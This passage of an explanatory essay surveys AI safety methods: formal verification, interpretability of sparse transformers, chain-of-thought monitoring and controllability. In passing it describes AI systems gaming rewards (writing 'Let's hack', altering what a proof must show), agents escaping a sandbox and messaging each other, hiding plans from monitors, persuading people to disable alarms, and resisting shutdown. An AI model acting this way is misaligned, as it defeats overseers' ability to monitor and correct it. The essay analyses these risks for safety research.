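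Engineers who aren't sure of the figure can include their doubt in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If the battery takes one step an hour and the chance of an oversized disturbance at each step is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability over a year of 8,760 steps is 0.9999^8,760, or about 42%. The actual probability may be much higher, because most oversized disturbances will arrive when the charge is nowhere near its limits. The value of ε has to come from measurement, not from the proof.

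Another precaution is to check the assumptions while the system runs. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, monitors check for conditions outside the world model, and a backup system with a simpler specification takes over when they detect any. The battery's monitor might respond to a disturbance of 6 by keeping the charge near 50 until an engineer has investigated.

The specification can be wrong even when the world model is perfect. Suppose a hospital relies on the battery and needs 30 units to get through a power cut. The system may let the charge fall to 12 units, which the specification allows, just before the power fails. Checking the system against the specification would not reveal the problem, because the designers left out the hospital's requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a capable system will be optimising against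 it.

Finally, a system may be too complex to verify. If a neural network controls the battery using 50 sensors, each with 100 possible readings, there are 100^50, or 10^100, combinations of readings. A verifier can analyze whole groups of combinations at once, but it may still run out of time or reject a safe network. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Mathematicians have also proved that no procedure can settle such questions for every program, though engineers can build programs that are easier to check.

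It often helps to verify each output instead of the network. The network proposes an action, and a few lines of ordinary code allow it only if the battery's charge plus the action lies between 15 and 85. This solves the problem completely for the battery, however large or opaque the network is, because a single addition or subtraction is enough to show whether an action is safe. Checking a proposed vaccine or a change to the tax system would take a far better world model.

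Tegmark favours replacing the network with a readable program that can be proved correct. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network's method into a Python program, and the team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has turned a large language model into a readable program in this way.

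When a system is too complex to verify, engineers usually know because they can't produce a proof. Errors in the world model or the specification are more dangerous because they can lead to a certificate that looks exactly like a sound one.

### Dickson's critique

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues from five premises that proofs won't provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

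Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used verification software to check the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The software could show that the computer's design was free of certain internal errors, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

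Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that every strategy for safe AI relies on some beliefs about the world, and that with a world model those beliefs are at least written down where people can examine them. That is an advantage over a developer's unstated assumptions. But their argument defends conditional guarantees, like the battery's, while Dickson objects to the stronger promise in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper that AI systems could never do certain kinds of harm.

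In the discussion that followed Dickson's essay, Omohundro defended the stronger promise, arguing that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Others doubted that this helps much. The approximations that engineers use for optical fibres are quite different from those for fluids or semiconductors, and they often rest on measurements instead of derivations from basic physics. So even if the laws are complete, engineers may not be able to use them to calculate what a drone will do in a crowded street.

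The second premise is that the worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to predict what it might do inside a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. It's even less clear what a verifier would have to simulate to show that a chatbot's answer will never mislead anyone, since the reader could post it anywhere.

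A designer can avoid some of this by choosing a specification that is stricter than necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among projects achievable in the near term, DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine that refuses anything resembling a listed sequence needs a way to compare sequences, which is much easier to build than a model of the body. But it wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous sequence unlike any on the list, and Dickson's concern is new pathogens.

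They also argue more generally that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that it could do so only if accurate enough models of the world were possible. But a verifier needs to know more than an attacker. An AI system might understand one weakness of a power grid well enough to exploit it long before anyone has a model good enough to rule out all the others.

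Third, Dickson argues that even a perfect set of laws would be useless without detailed data about the present state of the world. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map covers some 57,000 cells and takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people still have to correct it by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the basic point in a footnote, noting that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow generously for uncertainty, which would produce a cautious estimate of risk. Such an estimate could be very useful, and Dickson objects only to calling it a guarantee.

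The fourth premise is that AI won't make the approach workable in time. Dickson expected AI to get better at writing proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon produce accurate models of biology or society. If only superhuman AI could build those models, the guarantees would come after the danger already existed. Omohundro replied that AI might match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and that this would make safety applications possible.

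Omohundro's forecast has held up very well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of a theorem that had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dickson had expected AI to help with this part of the problem, so this progress doesn't refute the premise.

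Dickson's last premise concerns trust. Anyone can check an ordinary mathematical proof, but a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built that way. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't even tell which program is answering. Guarantees about real systems would therefore require continual physical inspection, which AI companies might refuse. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to address this with hardware that reveals tampering, such as a sensor that erases its secret keys if someone interferes with it. Attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro see this as the reason to extend the proofs to the hardware, though for Dickson it would be a reason to doubt the guarantee.

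On balance, the critique succeeds against proposals for provably harmless drones and chatbots, at least for now, but it is much weaker against proofs about software. During the exchange, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attack by AI. One participant objected that a hostile AI could secretly build its own infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

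Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), writing from inside the field, takes a position similar to Dickson's in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim far too much for it. In his talk, Tegmark instead proposes a law against general AI without quantitative safety bounds, comparable to the rules for selling medicines. The comparison fits the strong version of the programme poorly, because safety figures for medicines come from trials on people, not from proofs.

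### ARIA changes course

Safeguarded AI was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple directs the programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. The plan was to build a toolkit for mathematical assurance and to pay for specialised AI systems that could use it. ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed.

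Dalrymple explained why in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, every leading AI model had been more capable than expected, and Dalrymple now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. A dedicated team was therefore worth much less. Dalrymple had already concluded that the selection would probably end with no successful applicants, and when a colleague suggested stopping it at once, the agency's leaders agreed.

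The toolkit became the centre of the programme. It had been aimed narrowly at controlling physical systems, but ARIA now wants it to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and even informal knowledge. Dalrymple gave two reasons for choosing these areas. First, if AI is going to change society sooner than expected, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and researchers in information technology find out quickly whether something works. Second, AI systems are taking on longer research projects, and people need better tools for overseeing them.

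The leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which data can pass between a computer and a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A US military research programme showed a decade earlier that verification could make software meaningfully secure, and AI might make verification faster and cheaper. ARIA also plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can train models on them. A model would find it hard to cheat when a proof checker scores its code, because it has to prove that the code is correct in every case, not only those a tester thought of.

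ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and it doesn't mention any difficulty in modelling the physical world, but the new direction largely avoids that difficulty. A firewall handles data packets in documented formats, so its world model is nearly complete from the start. Nobody has a comparable description of a power grid together with its weather, customers and repair crews.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

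Proofs about software now take much less work than they did then, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had predicted. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid step and the model can try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is a small program.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the most striking result so far. Together with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs rely on. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

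1. The process starts from a fuzz harness, a short test program that feeds varied data into a library to see whether it crashes. Developers had already written these for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source code.
2. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple set of instructions. Extra checks make the program crash if it uses memory improperly, so that no such error can pass unnoticed.
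3. Software combines this program with mathematical descriptions of the processor and the Linux operating system, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
4. Claude writes a proof of the statement, and a proof checker called Rocq checks every step.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version.

The result covers 239 of these test programs. For each one, the theorem is that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory-safety violation and no failed internal check. This holds for any response from the modelled operating system. Some of the programs also test whether a library works correctly, for example by compressing data and checking that decompression restores it, and for those the theorem also means that these tests pass.

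Proofs on this scale would have been impractical for human experts. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their length at about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

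Because an agent could make a program safe by removing much of what it does, the scoring penalised repairs and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected. Anthropic and Theorem also logged and audited the changes. These measures are a sensible response to the reward problem that Bengio and Baum describe. They also show that the problem remains when a proof checker does the scoring, because an agent that can't fake a proof may still be able to change what it has to prove.

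These proofs have the same three components as Guaranteed Safe AI. The descriptions of RISC-V and Linux are the world model, the harness is the specification, and Rocq is the checker. The battery's gaps also appear here, even though everything involved is software.

Lim and colleagues concentrate on the specification. They give an invented but realistic example of a library that reads data in chunks. Its harness opens a stream, makes a single request for 64 bytes and closes it, and a verifier can prove that this sequence never goes wrong for any stream up to 64 megabytes long. But the library has a bug: it limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the number of bytes remaining. A program that reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more will read 16 bytes past the end, which may contain another user's password. Reading twice is normal use, but the proof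 doesn't cover it because the harness reads only once.

They propose replacing fuzz harnesses with verification harnesses, which would make calls in any order the library's rules allow, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have built these for 29 libraries and released them as challenges for others. Proofs about these harnesses will be harder to find, because the sequence of calls can be any length and the library's internal state carries over from one call to the next.

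Mistakes in specifications seem to be common even when experts write them. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a well-known set of 161 programming problems with formal specifications and judged 80 of the specifications to be arguably wrong, though the creators of the set had accepted them all. A typical danger is a specification that is true but too weak. A sorting program that only has to return a list in ascending order could return an empty list every time. RiSE MSR's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes how to catch such gaps by checking whether the specification is precise enough to prove things about programs that use the component. In the sorting case, an attempt to prove from the specification alone that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3 would fail and expose the gap.

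The world model is also limited. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) points out that, by Anthropic's own account, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different version of the standard C library. Leip's team at the security firm Zellic has proved a property of a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most servers and many laptops, but this was much harder than working with RISC-V. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. The x86 proof also assumes one particular processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference.

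Errors can also occur in software that the proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes testing a verified version of the compression program zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof language it was built on. The proof about zlib was sound, but the program depended on runtime code that nobody had verified.

### Why cheap proofs don't supply a world model

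RISC-V has an accurate mathematical model because people designed it to follow written rules. An engineer can look up what an instruction does, and a chip that behaves differently is faulty. Epidemics, financial markets and human relationships don't come with a complete specification. Scientists have to use observation and experiment to discover how they work, and their findings may stop being true when people change their behaviour.

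Automating proofs therefore saves a much larger share of the work in some projects than in others. In an invented example, verifying a piece of software takes 20 years of expert labour for the proof and one year for the model and the specification. If AI does all the work of the proof, the total falls from 21 years to one. If a hospital robot needs the same 20 years for the proof but 60 for a good model of patients, staff and accidents, the total falls only from 80 years to 60.

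Even in software, people have kept control of the modelling. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used AI agents in 1,595 sessions to verify parts of a compression library. The agents wrote the proofs, while people retained authority over the models and specifications. This division makes sense because a proof checker catches an agent's faulty proofs, but no comparable tool catches faulty models. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* adds that even a correct model written by AI can be arranged so that it is very hard to prove anything about it.

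AI could still help with world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as readable programs for experts to audit, and that other AI systems could look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. That should make modelling faster. But a model of a drug's effects has to match what happens in patients, and checking its predictions about a harm that takes five years to appear will take at least five years.

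Proofs about software can still reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by strengthening the barriers around AI systems. Verification could remove many software flaws like the ones that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in the Hugging Face incident. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agents from exchanging messages, since the permissions they used worked as designed. To prevent that, someone would have had to foresee the danger and write a specification that forbade such messages.

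The 239 theorems limit what can go wrong inside a library when a program passes it data. None of them is about Claude or any other neural network, and many of a language model's effects don't involve a software flaw. For example, an agent could persuade an engineer to switch off an alarm while every program on the engineer's computer works exactly as proved.

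## Internals that people can read

Proofs about ordinary software don't cover the neural network itself. Auditable designs are meant to let outside examiners see why the network acts as it does. Whether that is realistic depends on what people can read and how accurately it reflects what the system is doing.

### Three places to look

The hospital agent described earlier rewrote a patient file several times and raised the lowest satisfaction scores. An auditor who wanted to know why could look in three places:

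| | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computations (the numbers the network produces on the way to an output) | Whether the network distinguished true scores from false ones, even if it never wrote this down | Someone has to translate the numbers into concepts, and a wrong translation can look convincing |
| Written reasoning (the text a model produces before it acts) | A plan or motive in plain language, sometimes before any harm occurs | The text may omit the real reason or give a more respectable one |
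| Record of actions (commands, edits and messages) | What changed, when, and under whose permission | The same edit could be an honest correction or a falsification |

A model can't easily falsify the record of its actions if separate software keeps that record, but the record shows little about what the model would do in other circumstances. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm. The institute treats messages between agents as a separate source of evidence, and the Hugging Face incident produced a great many such messages.

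### Explaining a finished model

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. Most of this research starts with a finished model that nobody designed to be readable. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons one by one gives a confusing picture.

To understand a network, researchers often train a second one to reproduce its internal signals using parts that are easier to label, then study the second network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that such a replacement can reach the same output by a different method and may contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

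*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. A popular kind of replacement network represented a chain of several steps as a sum of direct links. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but not the steps that produced it. If a language model behaved well because it inferred from a prompt that someone was testing it, an explanation that linked the prompt directly to the good behaviour would omit that inference, which is the step an auditor most needs to see.

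The alternative is interpretability by design, which means restricting a network during training so that people can read it more easily. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt in which the most active neurons in a layer suppressed the rest. As a result, more neurons each represented a single concept. However, the suppressed neurons still carried faint mixtures of many concepts, and a later stage of the network could amplify them again. Restricting one part of the network had moved some of the mixing elsewhere, which is a reason to restrict the whole network.

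### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, so a weight of zero means no connection. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary, or "dense", model are nonzero. In these models, software kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

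The team then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, an algorithm removed as much of the network as it could while keeping the error below a set level. The part that remained is called a circuit. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

The clearest circuit decides whether a piece of quoted text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which are neurons or similar small units, and nine connections. It works like this:

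1. At the opening quotation mark, an early layer produces two signals. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type" signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, a component called an attention head looks back for the position where the quote detector is on.
3. The attention head copies the quote type signal from that position to the current one.
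4. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative signal makes it predict a single mark.

Two tests indicate that a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for its task. In the first, the team froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the circuit could still do the task. In the second, they froze only the circuit's nodes, and performance fell sharply.

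Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At those rates, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to read but less capable. Larger models do better on both counts, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

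Gao's team therefore doesn't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train for readability from the start "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. The team would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use them to learn which patterns to look for in larger models.

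They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one through "bridges" that translate each model's signals into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. This is a promising sign that the two models work in related ways, though both were tiny.

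Understanding how a model handles quotation marks is still far from understanding its goals. In a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forum post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked how the method would scale, presuming that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles would involve far more than a few neurons.

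### Sparse models in 2026

Researchers have since examined how much of a sparse model people can read without picking a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time. Their software deletes a weight, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model describe what those places have in common. Deleting one weight in a model trained on simple stories changed the predictions mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

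To test a description, the software restores the weight only where the description applies and measures how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery = 1 − (error with the weight partly restored − normal error) ÷ (error with the weight deleted − normal error)

Suppose the normal error is 2.00, deleting the weight raises it to 2.10, and restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers it to 2.02. The recovery is then 1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.8. A description passes if this figure is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight only where it doesn't apply recovers no more than 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half the text, because one that covered everything would pass without explaining anything.

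Short descriptions of individual weights passed reliably on fresh text for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. That is a large improvement, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable short description. The descriptions also identify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons in certain layers can be active at once. Most neurons then stand for a single concept, and moderately wider layers can make up for extreme sparsity. If that holds for much larger models, making them readable could take far fewer resources. Barez and colleagues also describe further training that makes each attention head in a finished model use only a few earlier words. This keeps performance close to the original and avoids training a new model from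 scratch, but it simplifies only one part of the network.

### Cognitive emulation

A sparse network may be easier to trace but still not reason like a person. In 2023, Conjecture, an AI company, proposed building systems that do reason like people, an approach it called cognitive emulation. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

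Conjecture distinguished control from the much harder problem of making AI want what people want. By control, it meant systems that do exactly what people tell them and have known limits. After trying many other ideas, it settled on cognitive emulation as a way to achieve control. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* describes the plan as training models for specific, predictable tasks, assembling systems from components, and using language models sparingly.

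In a system for processing insurance claims, for example, one component could extract the date and cost of an accident, ordinary code could compare them with the policy, and another component could draft a decision. This would leave less opaque computation between checks. A claims handler could check each intermediate result without knowing how a language model found the date in a messy letter.

However, each language model inside the system would still be as hard to read. People also can't always explain their own skills. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why, and designers can't copy steps that nobody can describe. Limiting a system to human steps would also rule out any better method that people don't use.

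Cognitive emulation hasn't become a standard way to build advanced AI. In August 2026 Conjecture's website still presented it as the safer alternative to general models with open access to tools, but the company doesn't appear to have shown a complete system that competes with them. Many ordinary scaffolds still divide work into steps that people can check, though a powerful general model usually does most of the steps.

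### Written reasoning as an audit record

General models now write out their reasoning in human-like steps because this helps them solve hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that this gives overseers an unusual opportunity, since the text can be informative.

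Models need to write out long chains of reasoning because a transformer processes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, and information can't travel back down the stack. To do more work on a result from a late layer, the model has to write something and read it in again at the bottom. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step, a calculation with 450 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least five passes, so the model has to write something down at least four times. A complicated plan to escape human control would probably need notes like these.

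The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning by habit, even when they could do the task without it. Some have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating. Developers typically reward the final result and not the reasoning, so training puts less pressure on models to make the reasoning look good.

Both reasons depend on how developers build and train models, and Korbak and colleagues identify several ways in which the text could become less useful:

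- As reinforcement learning grows, the text could drift away from readable English, because nothing in the reward requires people to understand it.
- If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, models may write what earns the reward instead of what leads to their answers.
- Training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning, since the same network produces both.
- New types of network could reason at length in internal numbers, with no need to write anything.

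Early measurements were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and that reinforcement learning had not made them materially less monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with more readable reasoning, though this would use more computing power.

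Monitoring had become harder by December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving, whether they read its reasoning, its actions or both. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. They base this on tests of leading models before release. Monitoring can still catch misbehaviour, but developers can't assume that a monitor that works on one model will work as well on the next.

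Commercial pressure may make this worse. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. That would be in tension with the company's rule, adopted after the Hugging Face incident, that automated monitors must read the reasoning of its more capable models.

Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports success in several settings, including with models whose reasoning had become less informative. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure: the text may lack the relevant information, the text may present it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. Missing information is the most serious, because a better monitor can't recover it. It is still unclear how well the gains survive further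 training or deliberate evasion.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy ways to measure two qualities, legibility and coverage, which a developer could track from one version of a model to the next. Good scores would not prove that the chain of thought gives the real reasons for the model's answer. A model could reach an answer for one reason and then write a clear, thorough argument based on another. It may also contain information that it can't express in words.

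### Does readable mean safe?

Barez and colleagues note that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. The assumption holds only if the explanation of the model's behaviour is faithful, meaning it describes the computation that really produces the behaviour, and complete, meaning it leaves out nothing relevant. Someone must also be able to check the explanation in time and act on the result.

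Even the evidence that weight-sparse circuits are faithful is disputed. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports an independent replication of Gao's main results and evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. A circuit can pass both of Gao's tests and still have this problem. The algorithm searches for any small part of the network that can do a task while everything else is frozen at average values, which never happens in normal use. The part that does best under those conditions may work differently in the intact network.

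Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are imperfect and recommend a stricter one called causal scrubbing, which swaps internal signals between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If their account of the quotation circuit is right, replacing the quote-type signal from one double-quoted text with the signal from another should not change the answer.

Completeness is harder to establish. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. The team found that some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, while others also respond to other things. An auditor could therefore know exactly what a neuron does for quotation marks without knowing what else it does.

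The share of a model that auditors have examined matters most when they find nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has such a circuit, that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the network, and that the team would recognise it if they examined it. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of a deception circuit from 10% to 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or about 7%. Examining 90% of the computations and finding nothing would lower it to about 1%. In practice, nobody has a reliable way to measure what share they have examined.

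Researchers can also believe an explanation is complete when it isn't. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. One team explained how the networks worked, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Since careful researchers twice gave incomplete explanations of such small networks, auditors of a leading model should be very cautious about claiming to understand it fully.

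People can understand every part of a model and still misjudge the whole. Another of Gao's circuits, with only seven nodes, determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One signal detects opening brackets, an attention head averages that signal over all the text so far, and a second attention head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Someone who understood each of these steps could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model counts how deeply the lists are nested.

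Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens into a nested list, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly outputs two closing brackets. If the list runs to 20 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.1, and the model wrongly outputs one. Each part works as labeled, but together they don't count nesting depth. The real model makes this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability.

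Gao's team predicted the mistake by studying the circuit, so being able to read the model helped. The successful prediction is also good evidence that this particular explanation is largely faithful. But someone had to think of asking about long lists. A person can work through the main possibilities in a circuit with seven nodes, but a model with millions of parts has far too many combinations to consider.

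Time is a problem even without the combinations. It took a researcher on Gao's team about a day to interpret each circuit by hand. At nine connections a day, one person would need about 3,000 years to trace 10 million. Automated tools like Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's are much faster, but auditors then have to trust the AI system that writes the descriptions. Computing power is also a constraint. According to Barez and colleagues, training a replacement network for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and leading models are much larger.

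Written reasoning is quicker to check because another model can read it while the agent works. But if a company's agents take a million harmless steps a day and that model wrongly flags 1% of them, people have 10,000 false alarms to review each day. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce that number but let more real problems through.

An alert is useful only if it leads to action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. OpenAI's staff had such an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue. More readable reasoning might have changed their minds, but someone also needs the authority to halt expensive work based on what they read.

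Blocking one harmful action is fairly simple, but repairing the model that proposed it is much harder. If engineers remove the circuit responsible, a backup route in the network might take over its function. If they instead penalise the model whenever its reasoning contains a harmful plan, it could learn to stop writing such plans down while still acting on them, and the developer would lose its best warning sign. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if a model becomes harder to monitor during training, its developer might go back to an earlier version. That would preserve the evidence but discard whatever the model had learned since.

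## What it means for a system to be controllable

A developer who finds a harmful plan in a model's reasoning still has to stop the system or change it. Four terms describe how well people can do this, and whether they would need to:

- A system is controllable if the people in charge can make it stop or change course, whatever it would otherwise have done.
- It is interruptible if they can stop it before its effects become unacceptable.
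- It is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown and not to work against them.
- It is aligned if it aims at what people want.

### A car told to stop on a motorway

Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop while it is travelling at 70 miles an hour. A corrigible car brakes at once but needs about 75 metres to stop, so if a fallen tree lies 50 metres ahead, nobody can interrupt the car in time. Another car's software might ignore the passenger and would block a shutdown if it could, but a police operator can cut the power through a circuit that the software can't reach. That car is interruptible but not corrigible, and the police can control it but the passenger can't.

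An aligned car might refuse a passenger's order to stop in a lane of fast traffic, for the passenger's own safety. A badly aligned car might choose toll roads because its maker earns a commission on them, yet stop or change route whenever the passenger says so.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses the same order to distinguish four types of control:

| Type of control | What the car does | What decides the outcome |
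|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of the motorway | The passenger's literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder | The passenger's words and the car's common sense |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet | The car's model of what the passenger intends |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, because exercise would do the passenger good | The car's view of what is best |

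The passenger has less say with each row. Explicit control could get the passenger killed, but aligned control is dangerous too. If the passenger smelled smoke, a car that guesses wrongly what the passenger wants may drive on for another ten minutes. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) adds that being able to steer a system towards the results one wants isn't enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

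A designer could combine two of the types by making implicit control the default and adding a separate emergency command that stops the car immediately. *Position* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which shapes what a system does by default, from controllability, which is whether explicit authority still binds the system when that default is unsafe or disputed. The paper acknowledges that such authority can make a system less useful, and that someone has to decide who holds it.

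Corrigibility has proved the hardest of the four properties to specify. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the four requirements set by Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in a 2015 paper. The system should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It shouldn't manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

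### The off-switch game

A machine could resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish most jobs once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three co-authors looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their model, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), provides the main argument that a capable agent could be controllable.

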